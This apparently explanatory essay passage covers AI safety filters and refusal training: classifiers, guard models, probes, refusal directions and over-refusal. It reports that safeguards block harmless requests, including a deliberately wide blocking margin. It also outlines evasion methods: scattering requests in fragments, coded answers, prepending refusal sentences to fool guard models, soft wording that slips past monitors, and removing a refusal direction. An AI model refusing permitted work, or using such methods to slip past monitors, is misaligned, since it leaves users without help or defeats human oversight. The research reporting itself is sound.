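Fixed-rule filters are also predictable. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, four Chinese services, each blocked the same requests in all five rounds of testing by Ablove and colleagues, according to a summary by Lantern. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Of 349 requests that led to a blocked answer, only 29 did so in all five rounds. This is probably because the model writes a different answer each time, so even a fixed rule gives varying results. Predictability makes a filter easier to evade, because anyone who finds a wording that passes can rely on it to pass again. But it also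 lets developers check that a correction works.

A person can read a list of 10,000 words and object to one of them, which is impossible with the millions of numbers inside a large classifier. This only helps people who can see the list. Chinese regulators receive the keyword lists, but the public learned about Copilot's list from an outside researcher and about ChatGPT's from users who kept triggering it.

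Fixed rules work best on exact identifiers, whose form shows what they are. Payment card numbers, for example, have a standard length and a last digit calculated from the others, so a program can reject nine out of ten random strings of digits that look like card numbers. Passwords are much harder, because people can choose almost anything. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes them as notoriously difficult to detect with conventional programming, and the company looks for them with a language model because the model can take context into account. A person's name is not an exact identifier, though it looks like one, as OpenAI found with David Mayer.

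The other good use of fixed rules is to list every answer that the system may give, rather than what an answer may not contain. Glukhov and colleagues sketch an email assistant that reports on incoming messages only through approved templates, such as one saying that a named sender requests a meeting at a given time on a given topic. A language model picks the template, and separate software can fill in the details. The list is short enough for the developer to check every template in advance, so even if the model picks the wrong one, the user still gets a sentence that the developer has approved.

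A letter-writing service could work this way with, say, forty approved letters about hedges. The man who wants to frighten his neighbour could choose any of them but could not get a threat, as long as the blanks accept only things like names and dates. A blank for free text would make threats possible again. If the service also limited requests to a menu and always gave the same answer to the same request, it could replace the language model with a simple table of requests and answers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that such a table would be far less useful than today's models because it would exclude many safe requests and answers.

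## Filters that learn from examples

A classifier can stop the veiled threat about the dog, which the word list missed, because nobody has to decide in advance which words matter. Its developer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If the harmful examples include enough veiled threats and the harmless ones include enough ordinary letters about pets, the classifier can often recognise a veiled threat even when its wording appears in none of the examples.

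The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, which the filter compares with its threshold. Suppose the letter-writing service's classifier gives 0.7 to the hedge threat, 0.4 to the woman's message that her neighbour has threatened to kill her dog, and 0.02 to a question about killing weeds. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter correctly blocks only the threat. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block the woman's message too, and raising it to 0.8 would let the threat through. With thousands of texts, some harmless ones always score higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold will block some harmless texts or let some harmful ones through, and the developer can only choose the balance between these two kinds of mistake.

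### Rare harm and many wrong blocks

The mix of harmful and harmless requests matters more than it seems, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

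Only 95 of roughly 5,095 blocks are correct, or about 1.9%. For the letter-writing service in the first section, one block in four was correct, even though its filter missed a larger share of harmful requests and blocked a larger share of harmless ones. Its proportion was higher because 2% of its requests were harmful, compared with 0.01% here.

In general, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share *c* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the others, then the share of its blocks that are right is

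*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the share of blocked requests that are actually harmful depends mostly on *f*. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas cutting the rate of wrong blocks from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. A request that this filter blocks has about a 1 in 54 chance of being harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 for requests in general. By the calculation in the second section, that is easily enough to justify refusing a request about a weapon. It would not justify banning the user or calling the police, since nearly all the people behind the 5,095 blocked requests have done nothing wrong.

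### Written rules turned into examples

Real harmful requests are too rare and too varied to train a good classifier on their own, so Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has language models write the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons classes acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these texts or wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the same content appears in many forms. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules and generates new examples. People can read the rules, as they can read a word list, but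 the rules affect the classifier only through the examples.

One classifier screens the request and another screens the answer as the model writes it. At each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, P(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ), where *y* is the label of the complete answer and *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold.

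Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. To succeed, a technique had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

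The improved version used a smaller model for the classifiers, many more rules about harmless content and new thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tested it on machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack it had not been trained on. It blocked over 95% of them, while the model's own refusals stopped 14%. On 5,000 real conversations it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and it increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose to about 1.74% of traffic when the rules covered all four kinds of weapon.

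The best figures from the two tests describe different systems, so combining them would be misleading. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all requests. The more usable version faced only automated attacks, and nobody had designed those by probing it for weak spots.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed a weakness in having each classifier read only half of the exchange. Some attackers scattered a request in fragments across a long harmless text. Others got the model to answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one such attack and 49% under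 another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the model's performance less.

Anthropic's new design therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request that prompted it. This takes 50% more computing than the old pair, so the next step was to avoid running it on everything. A first stage that needs little computing reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage that needs much more. If the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the company wastes a little computing but the user notices nothing, so the threshold for flagging can be very low.

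In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of numbers Claude already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the separate classifier's.

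The labels used to train the probe apply to whole exchanges, but two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph even if only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the opening hardly counts. They also average the score over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer.

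| System | Computing cost of the filters (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters on requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

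A flaw counts as serious here if one technique gets useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refuses less than the original because it has stricter limits on wrongly blocked requests.

The newer filters use far less compute, but the evidence that they are more robust is weaker. The last row is based on a single flaw, found in about 198,000 queries and 1,736 hours of work. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four flaws on average in that many queries, but if flaws turn up at random, they would have found one or none about one time in nine. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

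With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the filter in the example of a million requests would block 500 instead of about 5,095. If those 500 still included 95 of the harmful ones, 19% of its blocks would be right.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic made the opposite choice with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with filters that block many requests the company believes are harmless. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker in. Defenders need the same skills to repair their own systems, so whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking. Anthropic trains the filters to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request.

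| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
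| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

The large fraction in the third row is deliberate. The classifiers in effect use a low threshold, blocking a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band a "safety margin". It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because one that gets a request only slightly past the filter lets through something in the band, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

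When the system blocks a request, it tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. This makes a wide margin easier to accept than if each block ended in a stock refusal, because a programmer whose harmless question falls in the margin still gets an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one. In the earlier calculation, this reduces *C*, the loss from refusing a harmless request, and so justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm. An attacker's request also goes to the weaker model, so the design depends on that model either refusing or being less able to help.

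At launch, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The previous design triggered on 0.05% of requests, which is a far lower rate even allowing for sessions that contain many requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, which led to the model's temporary withdrawal. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

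In biology, Anthropic began with a filter that blocked almost everything. Harmful and useful work are hard to separate in this field: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. The broad filter let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise one. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms. Professional biologists gained little, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular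 design still go to Opus 5.

The next version brought a similar change in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people using its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. Requests to exploit them still go to an Opus model. A filter can block less because it is more accurate or because its owner allows more, and a count of blocks does not show which. The biology announcement also leaves this unclear. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful content, but gave no miss rate alongside the 85% figure.

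### An apology that hides the harm

A classifier learns whatever pattern best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the one its developer intended. Developers often build training sets by collecting refusals from well-behaved models and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used set, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". A classifier can therefore do well in training by treating an apology as proof that the rest of the answer is safe.

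In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in nine guard models, which are classifiers built from language models. They added a short refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, including one stating that the capital of France is Paris.

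WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict on 37.7% of the harmful answers when a refusal sentence was added, and on 0.7% when a control sentence was added. It had originally caught only 67.4% of them, so the refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct decisions. Two models trained on a similar dataset changed their verdicts on 21.7% and 16.0% of the harmful answers. Two others were trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers, such as explanations of the danger or offers of different help. They changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9%, hardly more than with the control sentences. This pattern supports the explanation that the training data cause the errors, although the models also differ in other ways. Smaller models were generally easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family.

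Feng and colleagues reduced the fault by finding the internal components that produced it in each model and switching them off, usually less than 5% of the total. Across seven models, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the models remained almost as good at recognising genuine refusals. The researchers added the sentences themselves, so the test measures how easily the filters are misled, not how often a chatbot would produce such an answer.

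### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

If the model behind a request filter also refuses harmful requests, the filter adds safety only when it blocks one that the model would have answered. Most tests, however, count every blocked harmful request equally, whether or not the model would have refused it.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, on 647 harmful requests. Each request had three versions with the same aim: a blunt one, a direct one and an indirect one that only implied what the person wanted. The model had eight tries at each version. It answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that it refused in blunt form but answered in direct or indirect form, 297 produced an answer that two independent graders both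 rated harmful.

Karne then ran seven filters on the same requests, with each threshold set so that the filter blocked 1% of 10,000 harmless ones. Four were guard models that read the text, and three read the target model's internal numbers. All of them did worse on the requests that mattered. These are the results for the indirect wording:

| Filter | Caught, of 307 requests the model refused | Caught, of 340 requests the model answered |
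|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The likely reason is that the model and the filters both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard by shifting its internal numbers in the direction that separates indirect from blunt requests, without changing the text. The share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A direction calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was responding largely to tone.

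Retraining helped, but the filter learned a new shortcut with each fix. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the answered requests in a separate test set, up from 24%. It also began to block 16% of indirectly phrased harmless requests, because every indirect example in its training had been harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings brought that down to about 1%, and the filter still caught 89% of the answered requests. But it now blocked 9% of harmless requests containing an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a stuck program, up from 0.4% before retraining. The two-word list made the same mistake with the weeds under the hedge. Further training only halved the rate of these errors.

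The study covers single requests in English, and language models wrote the variations. Its main results held for a second target model.

### How much a second layer adds

Adding a filter to a model trained to refuse helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful requests get past both. If the model and the filter fail on the same requests, 10% still get through, and the filter stops nothing the model wouldn't have refused anyway.

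Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for the cases in between. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, the correlation between their misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% a company would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

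Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly the failures of different safeguards correlate by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model that refuses rather little. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to the safeguard. Leaving out the strongest safeguard, a guard model, the correlations between pairs ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.62, because some harmful answers are easier to get than others even without a safeguard. No pair exceeded 0.62 by more than 0.026, well within the measurement error, and allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the correlation. The safeguards do tend to fail on the same requests, but this experiment provides no evidence that similarities in how they work are the cause.

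These correlations cannot be used directly in the formula, which assumes that both layers receive the same text, because each safeguard was tested on text written to defeat that specific safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the combined stack. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than expected from the separate measurements. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the predicted 60%.

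Only one of the seven layers, the guard model, helped much. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget, so the 3% rate was partly due to the choice of attack.

A second filter also adds its own wrong blocks, so some combinations look better than they are when compared with a single filter that blocks less. In Karne's test, the best single filter let through 153 of the 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was soft. The best pair let through 108, but it blocked 1.8% of harmless requests instead of 1%. When Karne let the single filter block 1.8% too, it let through 116, so most of the gain came from blocking more. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two filters missed the same requests more often than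 independent filters would.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their human attackers against different combinations of safeguards. The attack success rate was about 14% with trained refusal alone, 2% with a filter on requests added, and 0.5% with a filter on answers as well. The last filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other two safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier also agreed less in their scores on jailbreak attempts than the two classifiers did.

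The difference may come from what the filters read. Karne's seven filters read only the request, so a softly worded request gives them all the same misleading evidence. Anthropic's filters also read the answer, which has to contain the threat however politely the man with the hedge asks for it.

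## Refusals trained into the model

Most chatbots would refuse to help the man who wants to frighten his neighbour even without a filter, because their developers have trained the models to decline such requests. This training usually starts from a written policy, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Refusal training changes the model that writes the answer, whereas a classifier only produces a score that ordinary software compares with a threshold. After refusal training, the model is more likely to answer the man's message with an opening like "I can't help" and less likely to begin with "Dear neighbour".

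### Examples and rankings

The most direct way to train a model to refuse is to give it refusals to imitate. A developer pairs a harmful request with a good refusal, and fine-tuning makes that refusal more likely after that request and similar ones. The choice of examples therefore strongly affects what the model refuses. According to *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), outsiders know little about this choice because the training datasets remain largely proprietary.

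Next, people rank answers, and the company uses their rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score what the chatbot writes. These people need precise instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Vague instructions can also produce a model that is too cautious or that lectures its users. When the policy changes, the company may have to collect new rankings.

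A language model can do part of this work instead. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the judging model follows written principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. Mu and colleagues object that these general principles leave the judging model to decide what counts as harmful. They wanted to specify exactly which requests a model should refuse and how its refusals should sound.

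### Rewards from yes-or-no judgements

Their solution was to break the policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader, which is another language model, answers yes or no to each. Language models do this more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The probability that the grader gives to "yes" then goes into the reward:

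*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*₀(*x*, *y*) + *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the request and *y* the answer. *R*₀ is the score from an ordinary reward model, *φ*ᵢ is the probability that statement *i* is true of the answer, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that statement. (Some of the *φ* terms combine several statements into one, such as the probability that the answer is an ideal refusal.)

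Suppose the model produces three answers to the man with the hedge, and the ordinary reward model has learned only from rankings of helpfulness. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

| Answer | Ordinary score | Refuses (weight 2) | Criticises the user (weight −1) | Does what he asked (weight −3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threatening letter | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |
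| A short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A refusal that calls him a bully | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 |

The letter has the best ordinary score but the worst total, so training moves the model towards the polite refusal. A program finds the weights from sets of answers ranked according to the policy. It penalises any pair in which the better answer leads by less than 1 point. The polite refusal leads the rude one by only 0.8, so the program would tend to make the weight for criticising the user more negative. Requests that the model should answer have a separate set of judgements, in which a refusal lowers the total.

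Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. On an automated test, the version without safety training gave answers free of forbidden content 87.0% of the time and refused 2.2% of harmless requests. The version trained on human rankings avoided forbidden content 99.0% of the time but refused 15.6% of harmless requests. The version trained with the rule-based reward avoided it 94.0% of the time and refused 5.1% of harmless requests. The rule-based method needed only 518 answers labelled by people, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions, but it also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

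### Learning the text of the policy

In all of these methods, the policy shapes the training data, but the model never receives the policy itself and has to infer the standard from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the text of the policy to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, gives the model a risky request and collects the model's notes and answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the notes that refer to the policy, and the answer, so the model learns to produce the relevant rules from memory. In the last stage, the model answers risky requests many times,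 and a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes a request in a simple cipher. The model o1 decodes the request in its notes, restates the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses. OpenAI found that o1 did better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbreak attempts and at answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not show how much the policy text contributed.

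### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that learns when to refuse has to judge the request, and Karne's tests of filters showed that wording easily misleads such judgements. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in OpenAI's o3. The model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question that could have a dangerous use, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

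OpenAI therefore changed what it rewards. Under "safe completion", which it first used for GPT-5, one reward model scores how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

For the man with the hedge, a full threat might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its overall score is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is perfectly safe but nearly useless, and its overall score might be 0.1. An offer to write a firm, lawful letter could score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, the best result of the three. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a good alternative or a clear reason for declining.

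The policy also changed. Under the old one, the model was to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it judges whether its answer would make harm materially easier. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. But if the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give.

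To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They used about 9,000 requests from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests. In a separate test on 2,000 requests, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusing model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

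The failures also became milder. On 620 requests about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 is also newer and more capable than o3, so this comparison isolates the effect of safe completion less well than the one between the matched models. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

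*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that research outside OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its own approach keeps the same boundary between answering and refusing but tries to make the model explain its refusals and offer alternatives.

### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

The policies companies use in training are usually longer and more detailed than the ones they publish. OpenAI's main public document is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". An earlier version had a chapter meant to cover every reason for the models to refuse, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

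The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on judgement. OpenAI argues that models taking more consequential actions will meet situations their instructions don't address, so they need to understand what people intend and value. The Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation covers firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

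The new structure of OpenAI's Model Spec changes less about refusals than it suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Models also learn that ranking in training, which matters most for prompt injection. Users can still override some principles with an explicit instruction, and weaker guidelines with an implied one.

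One new passage, which fits the hedge dispute quite well, considers a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but should not treat its guess about what the user will want as the user's decision. So if the man's letter were merely rude, the model should perhaps ask whether he really wants to send it, and then help him. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Models trained on examples like these will learn little about the cases where judgement matters.

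A model may fall short of the aims in its published Spec. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods.

### What is left after training

When training ends, the policy, the grader and the reward stay with the developer. The finished model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, which it uses to calculate its answer one token at a time. No line of code tests for a threat and then refuses. With a word list, a program compares every message with the entry "kill", and the developer can delete that entry. But nobody can look up a language model's rule against threatening letters, and correcting it requires changing the numbers again and checking what else has changed.

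This is also true of deliberative alignment. A model may quote the policy in its notes, but it produces the quotation token by token like any other text. It can misquote a rule, or quote it correctly and then write an answer that breaks it.

At each stage of its calculation, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these points for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). In each model they found one direction in the space that largely controlled refusal. When they moved the points in that direction, the models refused harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.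 When they removed the direction, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

The experiment changes the direction and observes the effect, so it is much stronger evidence than a correlation. It also shows that refusal gives weak protection against anyone with a copy of the model's parameters, because they can alter those parameters. But one direction does not fully explain refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt and to only 22.6% when it had its standard one.

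Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, later found backup mechanisms for refusal in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a tool that splits a model's internal numbers into thousands of "features", each active on only some texts. Many of the features that mattered for refusal were inactive when the model read the harmful request. They became active and helped produce the refusal only when the researchers suppressed other features. Some of the important features concerned harm and violence, but most seemed to concern programming or punctuation. The researchers suspect that either the features' labels are unreliable or these features represent general grammar.

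Refusal also depends heavily on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had changed the probabilities mainly for the first few tokens of the answer. This makes sense because almost any model that has written "I'm sorry, but I can't" will go on to refuse, so making that opening likely can earn most of the training reward. Prakash and colleagues use a related observation from Arditi's group, that the probability of "I" as the first word of an answer is a good guide to whether the model will refuse. This dependence on the opening leaves gaps that jailbreaks can exploit.

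A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found one direction in a model's activations for how harmful a request is and another for refusing. Pushing a model along the refusal direction made it decline harmless requests, but mostly did not make it treat them as harmful. If this holds for larger models, a model that complies with a harmful request may still have recognised the harm. A detector that reads the activations might then catch the request, although the detectors Karne tested did poorly on softly worded requests.

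### Refusing harmless requests

A model that relies on such patterns can also refuse harmless requests. Early chat models often refused questions because of a single alarming word. XSTest, a set of 450 requests from 2023, tests for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and similar ones that really are harmful. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 machine-generated requests that sound harmful but aren't. Researchers still used XSTest in 2026, although it is too easy to show further improvement in some models. In the tests by Mu and colleagues, the model with the rule-based reward answered 99.5% of the harmless XSTest questions they used. Other models still refuse many of these questions.

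More recent research has examined which part of the training causes the problem. Safety examples usually begin with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then give a reason. To separate the effects of the two, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals.

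| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless XSTest questions answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless XSTest questions answered | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 56% | 5% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 75% | 4% |
| Reasons that name the act requested | 80% | 4% | 83% | 6% |

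The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a standard set. A model trained on the usual format refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained only on reasons gave instructions and still warned against blowing up a house. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the refusal also helped, raising Llama's figure from 39% to 60%.

Kim and Kim think that the stock refusal sentence teaches a shortcut. Because it is the same whatever the request, the model can learn to produce it whenever it meets a word or phrase like "shoot" or "blow up". A reason that mentions counterfeiting, for example, fits only a request about counterfeiting, so the model has to use more of the request to predict it. Feng and colleagues found a similar shortcut in guard models, which treated an apology at the start of an answer as a sign that the rest was safe.

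These small models were trained on a few hundred safety examples, far fewer than a commercial chatbot receives. The models trained only on reasons also answered somewhat more of the harmful requests in some tests. On MaliciousInstruct, the share answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. The two formats performed about equally on harder tests that include jailbreaks.

### Telling requests apart, or just being stricter

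Whether Kim and Kim's models improved depends on how one weighs a few more harmful answers against many fewer wrong refusals. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that a refusal rate mixes together. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

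*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0, while *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28.

The formulas make sense if one imagines that every request has a harm score and the model refuses above some cutoff. The scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is *d*′, so a higher *d*′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. The position of the cutoff is *c*. It is 0 halfway between the two centres, and negative when the model is stricter than that. (A real model need not contain any such score. The formulas only summarise its behaviour.)

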